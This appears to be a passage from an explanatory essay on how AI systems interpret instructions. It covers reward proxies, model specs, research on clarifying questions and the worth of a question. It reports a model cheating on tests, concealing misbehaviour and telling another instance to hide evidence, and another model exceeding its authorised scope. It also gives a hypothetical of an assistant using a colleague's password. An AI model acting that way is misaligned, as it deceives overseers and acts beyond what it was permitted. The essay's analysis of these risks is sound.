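The information need in a search corresponds fairly well to the designer's goal in these cases, the query to the instruction, and the index to whatever the system can measure. An index contains a stand-in for the content of each document, just as a measured objective is a stand-in for the quality of each outcome.

| Search | METR's test | Boat race |
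|---|---|---|
| Information need | Solve the software task by permitted means | Finish the race quickly |
| Query | The task's instructions | No separate instruction |
| Index | The hidden tests or the expected answer | Points for hitting targets |

The boat race is a less clear example, because the designers told the agent to maximise the score, which was also what the system measured. In METR's test, the instructions and the measurement are separate, so a model can pass the tests while breaking the instructions.

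The mapping helps distinguish different failures. DWIM dealt with differences between what someone typed and what the system recognised, a problem close to vocabulary mismatch. The lava example involves a missing condition, like the exclusion of drug therapy from the TREC topic on hair loss, so a system that represented Alice's reward perfectly would still drive into the lava. Inverse reward design cannot supply the missing condition, but it can identify situations where one may be missing.

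### Where the comparison breaks down

A person can reject a search result, but an agent's action may take effect before anyone has looked at it, which was Wiener's point about speed. A searcher who gets a document about pump housings loses a few seconds and tries another query, whereas the programmer at PARC lost files. The difference is smaller when a searcher unknowingly acts on incomplete results, as the lawyers who used STAIRS did, or when an agent works on a copy or can undo its changes.

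Training also puts much more pressure on a proxy than a query puts on an index. A query ranks a fixed set of documents once, whereas training tries out behaviour repeatedly and reinforces whatever scores well. Suppose that one attempt in 100,000 finds a loophole. Someone who looks at ten attempts has a 0.01% chance of seeing it, but a training run of a million independent attempts is almost certain to include it, and will then make it more common. Krakovna and colleagues add that a very good algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss, so a small error in the specification can matter more as algorithms improve. Some search systems face similar pressure because they are also trained on a proxy, such as clicks.

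An agent may be able to change both the measurement and the goal, whereas a query leaves the index and the searcher's need unchanged, at least until the searcher reads the results. The robot hand in front of the camera, for example, changed what the evaluator saw. Krakovna and colleagues also imagine a traffic system meant to satisfy its users, which could raise its score either by giving good directions or by nudging people towards destinations that are easier to reach.

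The largest difference concerns systems that can represent what people want. Word matching misses Kirk's paper on reed huts because nothing in the index connects huts with housing, and a better representation can fix that. The boat agent probably had no representation of a race to be finished either. But METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the evaluation environment and concealed misbehaviour. In some of the incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, the model tried to instruct another instance of itself to hide evidence. Concealment suggests that the model had some representation of what its developers would object to. The evidence isn't conclusive, because some of the cheating may have resulted from unclear instructions.

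If a model can work out the intended goal and still pursues another, a better account of the goal won't be enough. Inverse reward design infers what the designer wants, then relies on a planner built to act on that inference. Nothing guarantees that a trained language model will act on what it infers. Wiener saw a related conflict in the wish for machines that are both intelligent and obedient. He compared it to slavery in ancient Rome, where a clever Greek slave must often have controlled a less intelligent master.

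METR was somewhat reassured that the model's misbehaviour was easy to see. It credited OpenAI with extensive monitoring and with not training against the model's written reasoning, since such training could have taught the model to hide its intentions. METR said it might become more worried if later models appeared to behave much better, because they could have learned to avoid detection. Tests before release could not settle the question without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

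## How AI systems are told to infer, ask or obey

A model that can work out what its user wants still needs a policy for requests that leave something out. It can guess, ask the user, or do only what the user literally asked for. OpenAI and Anthropic now publish guidelines for how their models should choose. In 2026, researchers measured how well models identify missing information and ask for it.

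### One request under two policies

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), which presented the first version, listed asking clarifying questions when necessary among the default behaviours. The *Model Spec* (2025) gives an example of a misunderstood task, in which a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. To prevent this, the assistant should work out which of its actions depend on a guess about what the user wants, and check with the user where necessary.

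Most people who make this request would be happy to find their files sorted into folders, so the assistant can start there. It should ask before deleting any, because deletion is right only if the user wanted to get rid of them. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) summarise an August 2026 update to the Model Spec. The summary mentions no change to this advice, though it refers to some small unlisted edits.

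In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, OpenAI expects agents to fill in missing details themselves "while carefully controlling real-world side effects". Instructions also have levels of authority, and when two conflict, the model should follow the "letter and spirit" of the higher one. If the company that set up the assistant has told it never to delete invoices, the user's request to clean up doesn't override that. Moving the invoices to a folder that empties itself every night would break the spirit of the rule.

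In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to take instructions neither too literally nor too freely, and to consider the goal behind a request and any standards the user hasn't stated. For example, if a user asks for a clean desktop, a very literal assistant could put every file into one new folder, but the user probably wanted to be able to find things. An assistant that took the request too freely might reorganise the whole disk. The unstated standards would include not losing any files.

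The two policies lead to much the same behaviour for this request. OpenAI's advice starts from how far an action depends on a guess, while Anthropic's starts from what the person is trying to achieve. Both leave the model to judge when a gap is serious enough to justify a question.

### Ambiguity and underspecification

A request is ambiguous if its words have more than one reading. "Clean up", for example, can mean tidy or empty. Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, uses the term "encoding ambiguity" for the failure in which someone expresses a meaning in a form that also permits another.

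A request is underspecified if it leaves out something needed to decide what would satisfy the person. For problems with one right answer, *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a problem as underspecified if the rules and the known facts still allow more than one answer.

Ambiguity and missing detail can occur separately. "Sort the files on my desktop into folders" has only one sensible reading, but it leaves open whether to sort by date or by project. "Delete the old report folder" could mean the old folder for reports or the folder for the old report. Each reading identifies a single folder, so the assistant needs no further detail once it knows which reading the user meant.

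Ambiguous and underspecified requests call for different questions. An assistant can usually settle an ambiguity by naming the readings and asking the user to choose. When a request is underspecified, the assistant first has to notice which details are missing, and there may be many. The same difference arises in search, where someone who enters "python" can pick a meaning, but nothing in the title of the hair-loss topic reveals the missing condition.

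Abbaschian distinguishes ambiguity from a failure of inference, in which the words are clear but the listener reads in an implication the speaker didn't intend. If a user remarks that the desktop is a mess and the assistant starts moving files, the assistant has mistaken a complaint for a request.

### Details left open, left unsaid or not yet decided

When a request leaves out a detail, the user may not care about it, may have a preference they didn't mention, or may not have decided. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026), a review of 198 papers on interactive AI systems, separates these cases. It draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's argument that people can commit to a goal without settling every detail of how to reach it.

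The table applies their categories to the desktop, using invented examples. The responses are ones that Ram and colleagues found in existing systems.

| State of the detail | Ram and colleagues' term | Example | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user left it open | Underconstrained | Any sensible folder names will do. | Choose names and let the user change them. |
| The user has a preference but didn't say so | Underexpressed | The slides for tomorrow's meeting must stay where they are. | Ask, or show a plan for the user to correct. |
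| The user hasn't decided | Indeterminate | The user doesn't know whether the old drafts are worth keeping. | Show some options and let the user react. |

If the assistant mistakes the category, it responds in the wrong way. Asking about folder names wastes the user's time. If the assistant moves the slides without asking, the user may not notice until the meeting. A direct question about the drafts doesn't help much, because the user has no answer yet. This last case resembles the muddled needs that reference librarians dealt with.

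Showing options also has risks. Ram and colleagues point out that when a user picks from candidates a system proposes, different candidates would have produced a different intent. They also warn that over time people may come to think of a system's suggestion as their own idea.

A clear preference can still be tentative. "I should get rid of these drafts some day" and "delete these drafts" describe the same result, but only the second commits the user to it. Ram and colleagues found that almost none of the systems made this distinction. They suggest that a system could offer a preview when it is confident about what the user wants but the user is only considering it.

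Their categories describe what each system assumes about its users, since a paper about a system doesn't show what its users were thinking. An assistant has the same difficulty, because the request omits all three details and so doesn't show how they differ.

### How much do models think is missing?

The 2026 experiments on clarifying questions mainly cover the second row of the table, where an answer exists and the model has to obtain it. Huang and colleagues hid facts from models and let the models ask for one fact at a time. They measured how underspecified a problem is by k, the smallest number of missing facts that would settle the answer, whatever it turns out to be.

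In one example, the model knows that an animal can swim and must decide whether it is a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. It can ask whether the animal has gills, lays eggs or has feathers. No two of these facts separate all four animals, so k is 3. If the animal is a shark, the question about gills is enough. If it is a turtle, the model needs all three answers to rule out the shark, the dolphin and the penguin.

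The full test has 5,251 problems from mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge. The model could take up to 10 turns, or 20 in a set based on the game Twenty Questions. At each turn it either asked a question or gave its answer.

Correct answers are a poor measure of how well a model asks questions, because it may guess correctly. In an earlier medical test, a model with 30 billion parameters got about 60 to 70% of the cases right from the incomplete information alone. Huang and colleagues therefore also recorded whether the facts the model had collected left only one possible answer, regardless of the answer it gave.

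On the logic problems, models first had to say how many facts were missing. Their answers almost always indicated that something was missing, with "none" given for only 0.6% of the problems. But when two or more facts were missing, they gave the right number less than half the time on average. When exactly two were missing, they guessed too low more than four times as often as too high.

Choosing the facts was even harder. No model picked exactly the right set more than 40% of the time when two facts were missing, or more than 20% when three were. Telling the models how many to pick helped only modestly. They solved the logic problems when given all the missing facts, so the difficulty was in asking for them.

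A poor first question did little harm if the model kept asking questions, and stopping early was a more serious fault. On problems with at least two missing facts, Huang and colleagues compared runs that asked for a needed fact on the first turn with runs that did so only on the second. For 12 of 14 models, the share of runs that collected enough facts differed by no more than five percentage points between the two groups.

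The order of the questions mattered in the medical problems, which followed published diagnostic pathways. With pelvic pain, for instance, the next examination depends on whether the pain is acute or chronic. Models that asked in the wrong order gave less accurate answers even when they eventually got every fact they needed.

The models included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, which newer models have overtaken, so the exact rates may be out of date. The test also treats all questions as equally burdensome, whereas a doctor would weigh the burden of a scan differently from that of asking a patient's age.

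### Training a model to ask

In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) tested whether training could improve the questions a model asks. To create image requests, they split very detailed descriptions of photographs into separate details and hid between 1 and 15 details from each. A language model then rewrote the remaining details as an ordinary request.

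The assistant, Qwen3-8B, received only this request. It could question a simulated user, a language model that had the full description but was told to reveal only what the assistant asked about. The assistant then wrote its own description of the image, and another language model checked how many of the hidden details that description contained.

During training, the assistant made 32 attempts at each request. The reward was the share of hidden details it recovered, and training reinforced attempts that scored above the average for that request. The table shows results on 78 new requests.

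| Questions allowed | Hidden details recovered before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.8% | 13.6% |
| One for each hidden detail | 27.7% | 78.2% |

Training made almost no difference when the assistant couldn't ask anything, so it had learned to ask better questions rather than to guess better. The trained assistant still recovered 69.1% when the simulated user could lose patience and stop answering.

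The trained assistant was worse at deciding when to stop asking questions. In another version of the test, it could stop at any point, or ask up to twice as many questions as there were hidden details. With a patient user, it asked about 1.9 fewer questions than when it had to ask one per detail, and it recovered less of the hidden information. This fits Huang and colleagues' finding that models underestimate how much information they are missing.

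Pranav M R and colleagues then tested the assistant with 76 people over 456 rounds. Each person looked at a photograph and wrote a request for an image that would match it. They could answer up to 15 questions and stop at any point.

| Average per round | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in the questions and answers | 194.5 | 266.8 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
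| Gain in the image's similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

People answered fewer questions with the trained assistant and finished sooner, although they read and wrote more words. The final image also came closer to the photograph, but the gain was small and was measured by comparing embeddings, which can miss differences that matter to a person. Nobody asked the participants whether they preferred the result.

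They also had the photograph throughout, so they could look up the answer to any question, unlike someone who hasn't decided what they want. A related weakness is that the reward counts each detail equally. Weighting the details by importance hardly changed the results, but a language model assigned those weights, so they may not reflect what a particular user cares about.

### When a question is worth its cost

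Pranav M R and colleagues define the value of a question as the improvement it can be expected to make in the outcome:

V(a | h) = E[ max E(U(y) | h, a, o) ] − max E(U(y) | h)

Here h is the conversation so far, a is the question, o is the user's answer, y is something the assistant could do, and U(y) is how good that would be for the user. The last term is the expected U of the best action available now. The term before it is the expected U of the best action after hearing the answer, averaged over the answers the user might give. A question has no value if the assistant would do the same thing whatever the answer.

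Suppose a user says "delete the old drafts on my desktop". The desktop has drafts of a finished report and earlier drafts of a report still in progress. The assistant estimates a 90% chance that the user means the drafts of the finished report. Deleting the right drafts saves the user 10 minutes. If the assistant permanently deletes the wrong ones, the user has to spend 300 minutes rewriting them. If it only moves them to the recycle bin, the user loses 5 minutes.

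| | Permanent deletion | Recycle bin |
|---|---|---|
| Expected result of going ahead | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 300 = −21 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5 |
| Best result without asking | 0, by doing nothing | 8.5, by going ahead |
| Result after a correct answer | 10 | 10 |
| Value of the question | 10 | 1.5 |

A clarifying question that takes the user 2 minutes to read and answer is worth asking before a permanent deletion but not before a move to the recycle bin. The assistant is equally unsure in both cases, but a wrong guess does more damage if the deletion is permanent.

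The same figures show how sure the assistant would have to be to go ahead without asking. After the 2 minutes, asking leaves the user 8 minutes better off. If p is the chance that the assistant has the right drafts, permanent deletion beats this only when

10p − 300(1 − p) > 8

which means that p must be above 99.4%. For the recycle bin, the threshold is 86.7%. Making an action reversible can therefore save the user many questions.

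The calculation depends on the assistant's estimate of p. A model that underestimates what it is missing will tend to be too confident and will skip questions it should ask. The example assumes that the user understands the question and answers it correctly. It also evaluates each question separately, although the answer to a question that seems unhelpful may show the assistant what to ask next.

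### The case for literal obedience

If a system follows instructions literally, its user can learn to predict it, and a reviewer can check whether it complied by comparing the instruction with the log. The system also gains no powers beyond those in the instruction. A literal system would not have deleted the files that the programmer at Xerox PARC lost to Do What I Mean.

Hidden inferences are more dangerous in a chain of AI systems. Abbaschian imagines a head of state who tells an AI assistant to prepare a letter to the defence ministry, but doesn't say whether the ministry should prepare an action or carry it out. The assistant picks the more serious reading without mentioning the choice. The ministry's own assistant treats the letter as an order, and the minister takes the firm tone of its summary as a sign of urgency. Each step is an ordinary misunderstanding, but nobody has a chance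 to notice it. Abbaschian's taxonomy doesn't measure how often such chains fail.

Literal obedience works only if the words determine an action. "Clean up my desktop" doesn't specify one, so a strictly literal system would have to refuse or insist on a more exact command. The user would then have to guess the command that the system expects, and the naming studies of the 1980s showed that people do this badly.

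People can also audit an inference if the system records what it assumed. An assistant could begin its report with "I took 'clean up' to mean sorting into folders, and deleted nothing." Ram and colleagues propose going further by letting users inspect, correct and reuse the inferred intent. Few of the systems they reviewed allowed this. They also found that systems seldom track which parts of an intent came from the user and which from the system.

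When an action can't be undone, the assistant has to state its assumption before it acts, because a note the user reads afterwards comes too late to prevent a mistake.

### The case for inference

People normally leave things out of their instructions, so a system that waited for a complete one would rarely be able to start. Pranav M R and colleagues note that the omissions aren't random, because people often skip whatever seems obvious to them. Their participants could see the photograph as they wrote, were offered a bonus for a good match, and wrote requests with a median length of 74 words. Better questions still brought out details that would improve the image.

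A detail that is obvious to the user may not be obvious to the system, and a wrong guess can look just like a right one. In conversation, people often stop to clear up such problems, about once every 1.4 minutes in research that Abbaschian cites. Other research found that people are less likely to do this when they know they are talking to an artificial agent. An AI assistant that relies on its users to correct its mistakes may therefore leave more of them uncorrected than a human assistant would.

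In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the commentator thezvi accepts that a model has to follow the spirit of its rules to work well. But he expects trouble once a system is capable enough and under enough logical pressure, as in Isaac Asimov's robot stories. A system that acts on a rule's purpose could reason its way to setting aside the wording. He thinks "do what I mean" helps, and that language models are good at it, but doubts that it solves this problem.

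He offers no test of this prediction about future systems. Following only the letter of a rule wouldn't remove the danger either, because a capable system can find loopholes, as the agent in the boat race did.

### Authorised scope

An instruction has an aim and limits on what the system may do to achieve it. These limits are often unstated or set by someone other than the user. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

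A system can understand the user's aim perfectly and still go beyond its scope. Suppose the desktop is untidy because a colleague's program keeps saving copies of files there, and the assistant still has the colleague's password from an earlier task. Logging in and changing the program's settings would serve the user's aim better than sorting the files. But the user never asked for that and has no right to allow it, because the account is the colleague's. If the assistant considered only the aim, a better guess about what the user wants would make it more likely to go wrong here.

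The expected-value calculation doesn't settle such cases. Asking what the user wants gives the assistant information, and a good enough guess can sometimes replace that. A guess can't replace asking for permission, because the answer changes what the assistant is allowed to do. Even if the assistant is 99.9% sure that the colleague would agree, it doesn't yet have permission. Inverse reward design has the same gap, because it infers only what the designer wants.

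If an assistant asked permission for every step, users would find it tiresome and might start approving requests without reading them. Users can avoid some of these requests by setting limits in advance, for example by saying "sort anything on the desktop, delete nothing, and ask before you open other folders". They can do this without knowing what files the assistant will find.

Software can enforce some of these limits whatever the model infers. If the assistant's account doesn't have permission to delete files, the assistant can't delete them even if it misreads "clean up". Other limits depend on interpretation. An assistant told not to touch the files for tomorrow's meeting has to work out which files those are, and if it can't tell, it should ask before moving any that might be for the meeting.
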